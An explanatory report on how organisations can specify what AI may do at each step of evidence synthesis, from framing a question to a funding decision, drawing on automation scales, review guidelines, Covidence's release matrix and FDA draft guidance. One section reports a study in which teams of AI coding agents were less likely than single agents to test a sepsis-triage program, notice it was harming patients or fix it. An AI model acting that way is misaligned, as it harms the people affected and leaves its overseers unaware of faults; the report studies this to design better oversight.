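# Defining and enforcing AI's role in research, from evidence to decision

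## The path from evidence to decision, and why AI's place on it needs stating

Governments, hospitals, companies and charities often turn to research when they have a decision to make. To get from a question to a decision, someone searches for studies, screens out the irrelevant ones, extracts and analyses data from the rest, combines the results and recommends a course of action. These steps make up the path from evidence to decision. AI systems can now do any of them, alone or several in a row, and organisations that use these systems have to decide which steps AI may do and what a person must still do or check.

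The middle of the path is called evidence synthesis, which means combining the findings of many studies by a stated method. Its best-known form is the systematic review. In *Starting a review*, Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024) describe it as a review that tries to gather all the evidence that fits criteria fixed in advance, to answer one specific question. Their text opens the handbook of Cochrane, an international network that produces reviews of health care.

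This report uses an invented example to illustrate the steps. A health agency must decide whether to fund a screening programme, which would offer a test for some disease to large numbers of people who feel well. Its search for studies returns 5,000 records, of which 50 are relevant. Reviewers also use "screening" to mean sorting the relevant records from the irrelevant ones.

### The steps

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
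|---|---|---|
| Question | A problem on which the agency must act | A question precise enough to search on, with rules for which studies count |
| Search | The question, a choice of databases, search terms | 5,000 records, mostly titles and abstracts |
| Record screening | The 5,000 records and the rules | The relevant studies: 50, if nobody makes a mistake |
| Extraction | The full text of those studies | A table of who took part, what happened to them and how each study worked |
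| Analysis | The table | A result for each study, and a judgement of how far to trust it |
| Synthesis | The separate results | One overall finding, with a statement of how certain it is |
| Recommendation | The finding, plus costs, staffing and the weight given to harms | A proposal to fund the programme, reject it or change it |
| Decision | The recommendation and whatever else the agency's board considers | A commitment of money, or a refusal |

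The step in the first row takes more work than it seems to. Reviewers of health interventions usually break a question into four parts: population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). The agency has to say which people would get the test, which test they would get and how often, what the programme is being compared with, and which results count as success. Reviewers write these answers into a protocol, a plan they publish in advance so that they cannot change the rules to fit what they find.

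Searching involves a trade-off between recall and precision. JBI, an organisation that publishes methods for reviews, defines recall (or sensitivity) as the share of all relevant articles that a search retrieves, and precision as the share of retrieved articles that are relevant. The agency's search has a precision of 50 out of 5,000, or 1%. Its recall is unknown because nobody can say how many relevant studies it missed. Reviewers also use "recall" for record screening, where it means the share of relevant records that the screener keeps.

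In extraction and analysis, a reviewer reads each study, copies out the numbers and assesses whether the study's design could have distorted them. Synthesis may then be a meta-analysis (a statistical average across studies) or a structured description if the studies differ too much to average. The recommendation also depends on matters the studies may not cover, such as whether the agency has enough nurses.

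All this is slow. A guide from the University of Auckland puts the time for a systematic review at up to two years, with at least two people selecting studies independently. Cochrane asks for two people on data extraction as well, and won't publish a review by a single person. This makes AI appealing, especially agents, which are AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps with limited human direction. While a chatbot might give an opinion on one abstract, an agent could take the agency's question, write and run the search, sort the 5,000 records and draft a recommendation without anyone looking at the steps in between.

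### What the early steps take away

Each step uses only what the previous step passes on, so losses multiply. If a search finds 90% of the relevant studies and record screening keeps 90% of those, 81% reach extraction. Better analysis cannot recover the missing studies. Someone has to search again, which they are unlikely to do without a reason to suspect a gap.

People miss relevant studies too. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* reports a randomised trial in which 280 people made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts. At the 13 percent rate, one person screening for the agency would miss six or seven of the 50 relevant studies, and the board would read a report based on the other 43 or 44. A careful reader can catch a wrong number in that report by opening the study it came from, but cannot check a study that the report does not list.

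How much this matters depends on which studies go missing. If the agency lost seven at random, its overall finding might hardly change. Losing seven that have something in common is more dangerous. Lasserson and colleagues explain that if authors tend to publish striking results in English and dull ones in other languages, an English-only search makes a treatment look better than it is. Badly built searches have a similar effect, and Cochrane warns in its conduct standards that they can miss records in the databases they search. The agency could overlook a trial that found serious harm if the trial's report used an older name for the disease.

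Framing a question badly does more damage than losing a study, because the question affects every later step. Thomas, Kneale and colleagues (2024), in *Determining the scope of the review and the questions it will address*, call framing the question the "first and most important decision" in a review. The question guides which studies are eligible, how reviewers search, what data they collect and how they combine the results. They add that questions are often not value-neutral, and that one drawback of a narrow scope is that reviewers could choose it to get the result they want.

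Medical screening shows what a poor question can hide. Most people who take a screening test will never develop the disease, so the UK NSC (2026), the committee that advises British ministers on screening, requires evidence that a programme does more good than harm overall. If the agency asks only whether its programme finds disease earlier, the answer may well be yes, but the programme may still be a mistake. Cancer Research UK (2025) reports that screening for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, led to many children receiving a diagnosis and treatment they did not need, and that Canada, Japan, the United States and Germany withdrew their programmes. A review that never asked about overdiagnosis would have left it out of its results table. Cochrane requires reviews to consider adverse effects for this reason.

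The comparison matters as much as the outcome. UK NSC guidance distinguishes population screening from targeted screening, which is for people at higher risk. If the agency's question compares testing everyone with testing no one, the search will not be designed to find studies of targeted screening, and the board will choose between those two options without having seen or rejected the third.

AI can enter at this first step. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), a Spanish-language account of a feature in *Nature*, describes how Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, used Google's Co-Scientist, a system that generates scientific hypotheses. She wanted ways to attack MYC, a protein that runs out of control in most cancers. Before the system began reading papers, she and a colleague spent almost an hour correcting its version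 of the question, which treated certain protein clusters as the drug when they were the target. Without that correction, all of its strategies would have addressed a problem that does not exist. Overnight it read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and discarded 107 of them. Weeks later, Pertl repeated the request with the time and budget limits of a doctorate and got no viable hypothesis.

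This is a single, secondhand case, but it shows both ways that options disappear. The wording of the question fixed what the system looked for, and an automated sorting step reduced 108 candidates to one. Pertl could accept or refuse that one. She influenced the outcome mostly through her work in the hour beforehand, which required knowing enough cancer biology to notice the error.

### What "a human makes the final decision" leaves open

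Organisations that use AI in this kind of work commonly assure people that a human makes the final decision. That would be true of two very different versions of the health agency. In one, software removes duplicate records and people do everything else. In the other, an agent words the question, runs the search, rejects 4,950 records, extracts the data and drafts the recommendation before the board votes.

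The assurance does establish who can refuse and who has to answer for the result, and a board that distrusts a report can send it back. But in the second version, an agent selected both the board's options and its evidence, and a recommendation tends to sway even a reader who is free to reject it. The assurance covers who made the decision, but not who shaped it.

A decision right is the authority to settle a given choice, held by a named person or body. An operating model is an organisation's standing arrangement of who does which work, who decides, and how both are checked. The most visible decision right at the agency is the vote on funding, but there are others along the path, such as the right to settle the wording of the question, the choice of databases, or the rules for excluding a study. Software never holds a decision right under this definition, but it can still settle a choice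 in practice if the person who holds the right does not check its output.

Separating the people who shape a decision from those who make it is much older than AI, and often sensible. The UK NSC has a team that commissions outside suppliers to prepare evidence "products" (UK NSC, 2021), which the committee uses to form its advice. In England, ministers make the policy decision, and the committee says of its own role, "We make recommendations – not decisions" (UK NSC, 2021). So the minister who decides is at least two steps removed from the people who read the studies. The arrangement is tolerable because each party has a stated job and the committee publishes its criteria and review process. If a supplier left out a body of research, an outsider could work out who should have included it.

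An AI system that rejects records for the health agency has the same kind of influence as one of those suppliers, but there is no commission to check its work against unless somebody writes its job down. The *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (2025), from four leading organisations in the field, says that the people who produce a synthesis are ultimately responsible for it, including the decision to use AI. That does not tell the agency's board which of the eight steps an agent carried out, or whether anyone looked at the 4,950 rejected records. For that, the agency needs a statement of how much AI does at each step (researchers have devised graded scales for this) and who accepts the output.

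### Why the matter is pressing

AI is already a routine part of research. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, drew on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of those scientists use some form of AI every day. On average they reported saving nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

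Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that, in the same survey, 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved downstream in the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection. *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网), uses hypothetical numbers to explain how such a backlog forms. A group has ten good ideas a month and can test eight. With AI, it has a hundred ideas a month but can test only ten, which leaves ninety waiting.

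Some of the time AI saves also goes to checking its output. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time with AI use more than a tenth of that time for checking, and 46% use more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and three quarters.

These figures need some care. They are scientists' own estimates, and Google, whose staff co-led the study, sells the kind of tool it examined. Hall notes that recruiting through online panels may have brought in too many frequent AI users. The 41% who reported a growing backlog are also a minority. A longer list of hypotheses is a problem or a benefit only if the hypotheses are good, which the study did not measure, as Codreanu said in an interview with Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*.

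Even so, a laboratory with ninety spare ideas must rank them, and most will never be tested. In the same interview, Codreanu was optimistic that AI could also help with the ranking, using systems that score each hypothesis for feasibility, novelty and expected value. AI would then both produce the hypotheses and sort them. How much weight to give feasibility against expected value is a choice about the laboratory's purpose, and somebody ought to have the right to make it. There are signs that this balance is already shifting. About half of the scientists said that AI encourages safer projects in their own work, although a majority also reported broader and more ambitious research agendas.

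Evidence from another developer points to the same early steps. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. When exploring directions, the scientists often asked AI to propose what to investigate, but when developing a particular research question, they usually brought the idea themselves and asked AI to refine or evaluate it. After about a third of their requests, they followed up on the output, for instance by asking AI to check or revise it. They may have checked other answers outside the chat, which the messages would not show.

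Few organisations seem to have prepared their staff for this. *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 27% thought they had adequate training. The article notes that researchers are largely learning to use AI on their own. In an agency where this happens, each person may divide the work with AI differently, and the board would have no way of knowing how it was divided for the report they are reading.

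## How to write down AI's role at each step

To record how its staff divide work with AI, the health agency needs terms for how much of it AI does. Engineers and psychologists worked on this problem long before language models, mostly for cockpits and control rooms. Their best-known answer is *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens.

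### Scales of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separated four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying that action out. Designers can automate each one to a different degree. A cockpit system might gather and analyse data by itself but let the pilot choose the action.

Their ten levels describe who selects and carries out an action. At level 1 the computer offers no help. It offers every option at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if its program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

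This scale describes decisions, but most of the path from evidence to decision comes before the decision itself. An agent that gives the board one recommendation is only at level 4, regardless of what it did to reach that recommendation. The four functions are therefore more useful to the health agency than the ten levels. Within the first function, acquiring information, the three authors distinguished between organising material, which leaves all of it in view, and filtering it, which may not. Software organises the agency's 5,000 records if it sorts them by likely relevance, and filters them if it rejects 4,950.

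Others have since built scales for research. Electv Training's *AIR* (2026), a framework on the University of Huddersfield's website, has five bands. At A0, researchers use no AI. At A1, AI helps with comprehension, organisation or clarity, while people make all the intellectual decisions. At A2, AI tests reasoning or compares options for the researcher to evaluate. At A3, it automates particular tasks at scale while people check, correct and document the output. At A4, it materially shapes the outputs or decisions. Electv Training stresses that higher bands are not better and bring more responsibility for transparency and checking.

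Researchers choose a band separately for each of seven stages, from discovery to evaluation after publication. In the analysis stage, AI that explains a statistical output is at A1, AI that writes code for a person to review is at A3, and AI that interprets the findings directly is at A4. The framework also lists the main risks and checks for each stage, such as the risk of restricting the scope too early during discovery.

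These stages suit a laboratory project or a thesis better than a systematic review. In a review, searching, record screening and extraction would probably fall under a single stage, implementation. An A3 for that stage could mean that AI transcribed some tables or that it classified all 5,000 records.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, divides the work of AI companies more finely in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The paper covers more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

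| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is handy for lookups, brainstorming or polishing, but people work as before |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces |
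| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic has since rated its own research on this scale, using the labels AL0 to AL5. Epoch AI calls its ratings subjective and its list a first attempt. The part most worth borrowing may be its rule that two parts of a task count as separate tasks if AI would plausibly take them over at very different times. Epoch AI wanted tasks this specific because O*NET, a standard database of about 1,000 American jobs, describes tasks too broadly to rate. One entry for computer scientists covers analysing problems to develop "solutions involving computer hardware and software".

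### Why one level for a whole project misleads

Suppose two teams at the agency rate their projects on Epoch AI's scale. One team uses AI at level 2 for all eight steps, so a person reviews everything. The other uses level 5 for searching, record screening and extraction, level 1 for the question, and no AI for the remaining four steps. Both projects average 2, but in the second, nobody has looked at the rejected records or compared any extracted number with its source study.

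Reporting the highest level instead of the average would not help much, because a team whose software removes duplicate records unsupervised would score 5, the same as one whose software writes the recommendation unsupervised.

AI may need different roles within a single step. *ARISMA* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted reviews, divides the entries in an extraction form by how much harm an error would do. AI may fill in descriptive entries, such as the country or the type of study, for a person to verify quickly. It may suggest interpretive entries, such as the reason a programme struggled, but people must make the final decision. A person must also check the source to confirm every number that matters to the result, such as a sample size or an effect estimate. The agency might reasonably put AI at level 4 for the country and level 2 for the number of deaths.

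### The parts of a role specification

A level only summarizes AI's role. The agency's staff can learn from Level 3 that a person makes the decisions, but not who that person is or which files the software may open. These details belong in a role specification, a written statement of what AI may and may not do at each step and who accepts its output.

The description of AI's role at each step should begin with the permitted inputs and tools. Moghaddam and Alipour recommend sorting material by sensitivity before any AI processes it. Titles and abstracts are usually low-risk. Full texts, unpublished manuscripts and anything with personal data need more care, because a team that uploads them to an outside service may breach a licence or lose control over who stores them. Moghaddam and Alipour consider public chatbots the least suitable route for high-stakes reviews, and often prefer a model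 on the institution's own machines for sensitive documents. Tools also need limits. An AI agent with access to a medical database can run a search, but if it can also use the agency's email, it could write to a study's authors in the agency's name.

The form of AI's output determines how much work it takes to check. A reviewer who sees only "exclude" has to read the whole abstract again, but can check "exclude, because the participants already had the disease" in seconds if the relevant sentence is quoted alongside it. When AI helps to judge full texts, Moghaddam and Alipour advise reviewers to require a page or section reference for each recommendation and to reject any judgement without traceable support. They also recommend writing the eligibility criteria as decision rules that cover awkward cases, such as conference abstracts and study protocols. If a rule is vague, the software decides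 how to handle those cases, and reviewers may not notice.

No list of forbidden acts can be complete, so the specification needs a default. Le Cong, a Stanford professor and co-founder of the laboratory AI venture LabOS, recommended one in comments to the biotechnology magazine GEN: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." A list is still useful for acts that look helpful, such as estimating a number that a study failed to report, because a hurried reviewer might approve them.

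Someone must also accept the output of each step, which means checking it against an agreed standard and taking responsibility for it afterwards. The specification should identify this person by name or job title, not as "the review team", because each member of a team can assume that another has checked.

Escalation rules set out when AI must stop and pass a case to a person. They work best when the trigger is something anyone can observe, such as a study reporting two different figures for the same result. A rule to escalate "when unsure" depends on how well a model can estimate its own reliability, which the agency would have to test separately.

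Finally, the specification needs to list the events that trigger a review, because a tool may change after it passes a test. Moghaddam and Alipour call for a new test after particular events and treat testing at fixed intervals as optional. The events include any change to the model, its version, its interface or its settings, and any amendment to the prompts or eligibility criteria. They also include a material change in the records, such as the addition of a new database, and signs of trouble, such as people overriding the AI more often than before.

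A new model version is easy to miss because a company can update a model on its own servers without notice. Moghaddam and Alipour recommend keeping a small set of sentinel studies, which the team already knows to be relevant, and rerunning the tool on them after each of these events. In a living review, which its authors update continually, they want this test at every scheduled update. The agency could also run it at the start of each working session, which would take little effort and catch unannounced updates.

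### The health agency's specification

The agency might fill in its specification as follows, with Epoch AI's levels in brackets. The levels are cautious because the board's decision will affect many healthy people.

| Step | AI may use | AI produces | AI must not | Who accepts the output | AI stops and refers to a person when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question (2) | The draft question; earlier reviews | Other wordings, comparisons and harms to consider | Change the question or the eligibility rules | Head of the review | The draft lacks a population, intervention, comparison or outcome |
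| Search (2) | The approved question; lists of database subject terms | Search terms, with a version for each database | Run the final search or drop a database | Librarian | A trial search misses a sentinel study |
| Record screening (3) | Titles, abstracts, eligibility rules | "Keep" or "exclude" for each record, with the relevant sentence | Remove a record, or read the human screener's choices | Lead reviewer | Its choice differs from the human screener's, or a record has no abstract |
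| Extraction (3) | Full texts, on the agency's own system | A completed form, with a page reference for every entry | Estimate a missing number | A reviewer who compares every number with the study | The text and a table give different numbers |
| Analysis (2) | Full texts; the checked form | Passages that bear on how far to trust each study | Rate a study | Methodologist | It finds no passage on a point that the rating covers |
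| Synthesis (2) | Checked results only | Code for the planned analysis; a draft description of the results | Choose the statistical method, or add a claim that the results do not contain | Statistician | The code fails, or a second run gives a different answer |
| Recommendation (1) | The finding; the draft recommendation | A list of places where the two conflict | Propose funding, rejecting or changing the programme | Chair of the advisory group | The draft relies on a finding that is not in the synthesis |
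| Decision (0) | Nothing | Nothing | Take any part | The board | Does not apply |

A note under the table should list the changes that require retesting, which are the same for every row. If the team introduces a new model version, prompt, eligibility rule or database, AI stops work on the affected steps until the person who accepts its output for those steps has retested it.

In the row for record screening, a person still reads all 5,000 records and AI replaces only the second reader, so the agency loses most of the time AI could save. A bolder agency would let AI reject clearly irrelevant records by itself. Readers can't tell from the table whether that would be wise, but they can see the choice, so someone has to defend it.

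### What existing rules require

Much of this goes beyond what the main publishers of reviews require. In the *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence allow authors to use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the synthesis. The four organisations support the aims of RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of recommendations for everyone who works on syntheses, including the developers of AI tools. They based their statement on version 2.1, which was still in development in September 2025, and tell authors to use the most recent version. The agency should therefore record which version it followed.

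Authors must report any AI that "makes or suggests judgements". This covers judgements about which studies are eligible, how biased they are, what data they contain, how to combine them and how certain the result is. Authors must also report AI that drafts a plain-language summary, but generally not AI that only corrects spelling or grammar. If the rule covered only AI that makes judgements, a team could leave out a system whose suggestions its reviewers always accepted, on the grounds that people had made all the decisions.

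The four organisations provide a template paragraph for the protocol. Authors fill in the tool's name, version and developer, its purpose, any customisation, the reasons for trusting it in this synthesis, and its known limitations. In the finished review, they should add any financial or other interest they have in the tool and, where practical, describe how they verified its output. But the template has no place to state what the AI must not do, who accepts its output or when it must stop. The statement calls for "human oversight" but doesn't specify what form it should take.

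ARISMA comes closer to a full role specification. Moghaddam and Alipour want every protocol to include an appendix on AI methods that lists the task, the tool and its version, the prompts, the type of input, how the tool's performance is tested, the rules for human oversight and for stopping, and the ways the tool might fail. If AI use changes during the review, the team must date and justify the amendment. Their guidelines divide a review into six phases: framing, protocolization, retrieval, selection and enrichment, evidence structuring, and synthesis and reporting. The agency would have to write its own rules for the recommendation and the decision, which come after these phases.

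ARISMA also sorts the uses of AI by the kind of influence they have:

- **Assistive** uses include suggesting search terms, removing duplicates, ranking records and pre-filling forms. They are generally the easiest to justify.
- **Adjudicative** uses include classifying records and judging whether a study is eligible. The team must first measure the AI's performance against human judgements.
- **Generative** uses include drafting summaries, labels and interpretations. The output counts only as a draft, never as evidence, and must rest on data that people have already verified.

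These categories add something a numerical level leaves out, but the same use can change category depending on what people do next. Ranking the agency's 5,000 records is assistive if somebody reads them all, but if the reviewers stop after the first 1,000, the ranking has in effect excluded the other 4,000. A specification that permits ranking must therefore include a rule for when to stop reading.

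ARISMA has three tiers for AI's role in screening titles and abstracts. In the low-trust tier, AI only ranks or labels records. In the moderate-trust tier, it may recommend exclusions. In the tier for high-consequence reviews, such as those behind formal guidelines, it may act as a second reviewer or a prefilter, or help set priorities, but it must not exclude a record on its own unless the team has evidence from the same field and an explicit justification. The team assigns a tier after testing the tool on records that people have already judged, and can withdraw that tier later.

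Moghaddam and Alipour describe the middle tier inconsistently. In one passage, people check every exclusion until the tool reaches a preset sensitivity, which suggests they may then stop. In another, people always decide whether an exclusion stands. The difference could change the agency's reading load by nearly 5,000 abstracts, so it would have to choose one version and write it down.

Two researchers at the University of Southern Denmark proposed the ARISMA guidelines. They consulted 21 researchers and information specialists to find omissions and unclear wording, then revised the guidelines. It is not yet known whether teams that follow them produce better reviews.

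### Where people want the line

Methodologists wrote these rules, and the researchers who use AI may have other priorities. The American research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 natural, applied and social scientists for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026). Many wanted to give AI time-consuming work, such as processing large datasets, writing code, documenting procedures and administration. They hoped to spend the time saved on fieldwork, mentoring and new ideas.

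The researchers worried mostly about what they would be unable to see. Several checked AI's answers against the original publications because they feared subtle errors in confident prose. They also worried that tools would retrieve only the studies that support a favoured hypothesis. A correct answer was not always enough for them. Ai2 grouped their concerns into validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency, and concluded that researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the requested method and what information it accessed. A role specification should cover most of these concerns. Privacy, for example, depends on which inputs are permitted, and accountability depends on who accepts the output.

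Ai2 also concluded that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on. This is reasonable, but the 17 participants came from a network Ai2 had built through earlier surveys, so their answers can't establish how common any of these views are. Ai2 develops AI tools for scientists, so it has an interest in what scientists will accept.

Cong divides the work differently, separating aims from execution. In the laboratory he described to GEN, scientists set the objectives and constraints, govern the risks and interpret the results, while AI carries out the experiment. He compares this to a self-driving car, where people choose the destination but don't need to do all the driving.

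Having people set the aims and AI carry out the work suits a laboratory with a detailed protocol. Cong points out that labs often fail to reproduce results because someone skipped a step or used a slightly different protein, and a machine can repeat such details exactly. The comparison to a car works less well for a systematic review. A car's route does not usually change where its passengers want to go, but the way an agent screens records can change what the board concludes. A rule that gave AI all the execution would let it reject 4,950 records as a matter of routine.

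People also need somewhere to learn to set good constraints. One early-career biologist told Ai2 about deliberately limiting AI use while learning skills to teach future students. Another researcher doubted that a correct result was enough if the researcher had learned nothing from producing it. The agency's table depends on a librarian who can recognise a bad search and a methodologist who can recognise a biased study. If their successors only ever approve AI's work, the people named in the "who accepts" column will gradually become less able to catch these problems. To maintain these skills, the agency could reserve some reviews, or some part of each review, for staff to do by hand.

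### Who answers for the whole path

A specification written step by step can let faults in the overall process go unnoticed. If the agency gives searching, screening and extraction to three different agents, each may follow only its own row of the table.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found this kind of failure in software projects. They gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine agents, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

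The agents had to choose between missing too many sepsis cases and going over budget. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, and a program had to treat at least 27 people, at $4,000 each, to catch enough of them. Discharging the other 73 cost $500 each, so the average was at least $1,445 per patient, which was over budget.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 5 points or less for the two weakest. On another task, which set the accuracy of recommended news articles against their popularity, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An organisation therefore cannot use tests of one agent, or even tests of the same team on different work, to predict how a team of agents will behave.

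To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it was harming patients, and less likely to attempt a fix if they did. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders in emergencies. Across all the models, the single agent's estimated advantage fell from 24 points to 4 once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. The explanation was weaker on the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The study covered only Anthropic's models.

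Several obvious remedies were unreliable. On the sepsis task, the gap remained when agents reviewed one another's work and when the researchers told all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety. Making one coder the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and the power to change any file, helped more, although the effect varied between models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document in which the project manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work. The document alone did not make agents test more, but Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made their decisions more cautious. A similar pairing, with an ethics lead, also worked best when teams running an older model, Opus 4.1, wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients.

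Evidence synthesis is different work, but the agency would divide it in much the same way. The agency's table needs a ninth row, for the path as a whole, and that row should name one person, because the joint statement makes the people who produce a synthesis responsible for it. An agent could test the path by taking ten studies that the agency already knows to be relevant and tracing whether all ten reach the synthesis with the right numbers. But the agency should not give that agent the safety lead's power to change any file, because it could then overwrite a number that a reviewer had already checked. The agent should report any fault to the person named in the ninth row, who decides which step to reopen.

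## Choosing the role from the cost of error, the oversight and the measured performance

The health agency's role specification requires a person to read all 5,000 records. Before letting AI reject some of them unread, the agency would need to know how much harm a wrong rejection could do, how likely somebody is to notice it, and how often the software makes that mistake. A software supplier, two drug regulators and a group of review methodologists have each developed a way to weigh these factors. They disagree most about whether good test results can make up for weak oversight.

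### Covidence's decision matrix

Covidence is a not-for-profit organisation that sells a platform for running systematic reviews. In *Beyond evaluation*, Covidence describes the matrix its staff use to decide which AI features to release.

They first grade the impact of an error by its worst outcome. The grade is "none" if the error would not materially change the review's conclusions, as when software sorts records into a poor order. It is "moderate" if the effect would be minimal, as with a wrong entry for a minor detail, and "catastrophic" if the error could compromise the conclusions, as when software excludes a relevant study.

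They then describe what reviewers do. Under "full control", reviewers make every decision and can easily spot mistakes. Under "decide", software suggests an answer and a reviewer accepts or rejects it. Under "oversee", software decides first and a reviewer audits the results.

Together, the two grades determine how well the model must perform. The required performance rises with the harm an error could do and with how much reviewers rely on the software to avoid it. It is rated from very low to very high, and Covidence sets "medium" at the level two independent reviewers reach when they work to a consensus. Staff then turn the rating into a number for the task, such as a minimum recall. A developer can also start from a model's measured performance and work out which tasks it suits and what oversight it needs.

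The grade for impact depends on oversight. A poor ranking is harmless if somebody reads every record, but catastrophic if reviewers stop partway down the list. The agency therefore has to decide how people will use an output before it grades its impact.

Covidence reports that Cochrane has drawn on the matrix for editorial guidance on disclosing AI use. This gives the matrix some standing outside the company, but it is still a supplier's method for judging its own products.

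### One feature released, one withheld

Covidence has published two cases in which the matrix led to opposite decisions.

| | Suggesting a study's sponsor | Excluding records automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of an error | Moderate | Catastrophic |
| Oversight | Decide | Oversee |
| Required performance | Medium: precision and recall of at least 80–85% | Very high: recall of at least 98% |
| Source of the minimum | Published research on review methods | A survey of Covidence users |
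| Measured performance | 92.2% precision, 100% recall | 98.6% recall on average, but 65.7% to 100% in single reviews |
| Outcome | Released | Withheld |

Covidence tested the sponsor feature on 107 open-access studies. Two people had independently extracted the sponsor from each study and then agreed on an answer. The 95% confidence interval for precision ran from 88.6% to 95.7%, so even its lower end was above the threshold. The feature shows a supporting quotation beside each suggestion, and a reviewer has to accept or reject the suggestion. If the feature made one suggestion for each of the agency's 50 studies, about four would be wrong.

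Recording four sponsors incorrectly might not matter, but if the agency suspected that the test's manufacturer had paid for the most favourable trials, the sponsor would be one of the most important entries in the table. Covidence has to choose one grade for thousands of review teams, while the agency can choose its own grade for each entry.

The feature that Covidence withheld used a language model to interpret a review's eligibility criteria and reject clearly irrelevant records before anyone began screening. Reviewers could see and restore the rejected records, but Covidence did not want them to check every one, because that would only replace screening with verification. Covidence measured average recall of 98.6% in development and 98% in a trial with users, but recall fell to about 66% in some reviews.

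The agency would miss about one of its 50 relevant studies at 98.6% recall and 17 at 65.7%. In return, its reviewers would have about 900 fewer abstracts to read, based on Covidence's estimate of an 18% saving.

The 65.7% recall is unlikely to be the result of a very small review, where missing one of three relevant studies would lower recall to 67%. If 65.7% is the plain share of relevant studies kept in one review, that review had at least 35 of them, since no fraction with a smaller denominator rounds to 65.7%. The software would have missed at least 12.

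Covidence could not reliably predict which reviews a model would perform poorly on. Performance depended heavily on how teams had written their eligibility criteria, and the agency would have no way of knowing whether its own wording would cause problems. Covidence concluded that the lower bound of performance, rather than the mean, determines whether a model is safe to use.

"Lower bound" can mean the lower end of a confidence interval for the average or the result in the worst review, and a supplier might quote the more flattering one. Testing more reviews measures the average more precisely and so narrows the interval, but it doesn't improve the worst result. With enough reviews, the withheld feature could have had an interval of 98.5% to 98.7% and still lost a third of the relevant studies in one review. The agency should ask for the spread across reviews as well as the interval.

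Covidence does let one narrower tool reject records by itself. The tool identifies reports that are unlikely to describe a randomised trial, and its recall was above 99% in independent evaluation. Its behaviour is easier to predict because the definition of a randomised trial does not change with each team's wording. Covidence still restricts it to medical and healthcare reviews. The agency could use it only if its rules admitted only randomised trials, but much of the research on how accurately tests detect disease is not randomised.

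### Influence and consequence: the FDA's framework

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a related method in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The guidance does not cover drug discovery, or internal uses, such as help with writing a submission, that don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

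A company following the draft would first state the question that the model helps to answer. It would then define the context of use, meaning the model's role and scope in answering the question, including whether other evidence will also be used. Next it would rate the risk, plan how to show that the model is credible, carry out the plan, document the results and decide whether the model is adequate.

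The risk rating combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong answer to the question would be, taking into account how likely that outcome is. The FDA illustrates the rating with two hypothetical drugs.

Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant was observed as an inpatient for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants a model to predict who is at low risk and can go home. The model alone would decide who goes home, so its influence is high. A participant wrongly classified as low risk could have the reaction far from proper treatment, so the consequence of an error is also high. The FDA rates the overall risk as high.

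Drug B comes in vials, and a model inspects images of every vial to see whether it holds the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence of a model error is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch. This lowers the model's influence, and the FDA rates the overall risk as medium.

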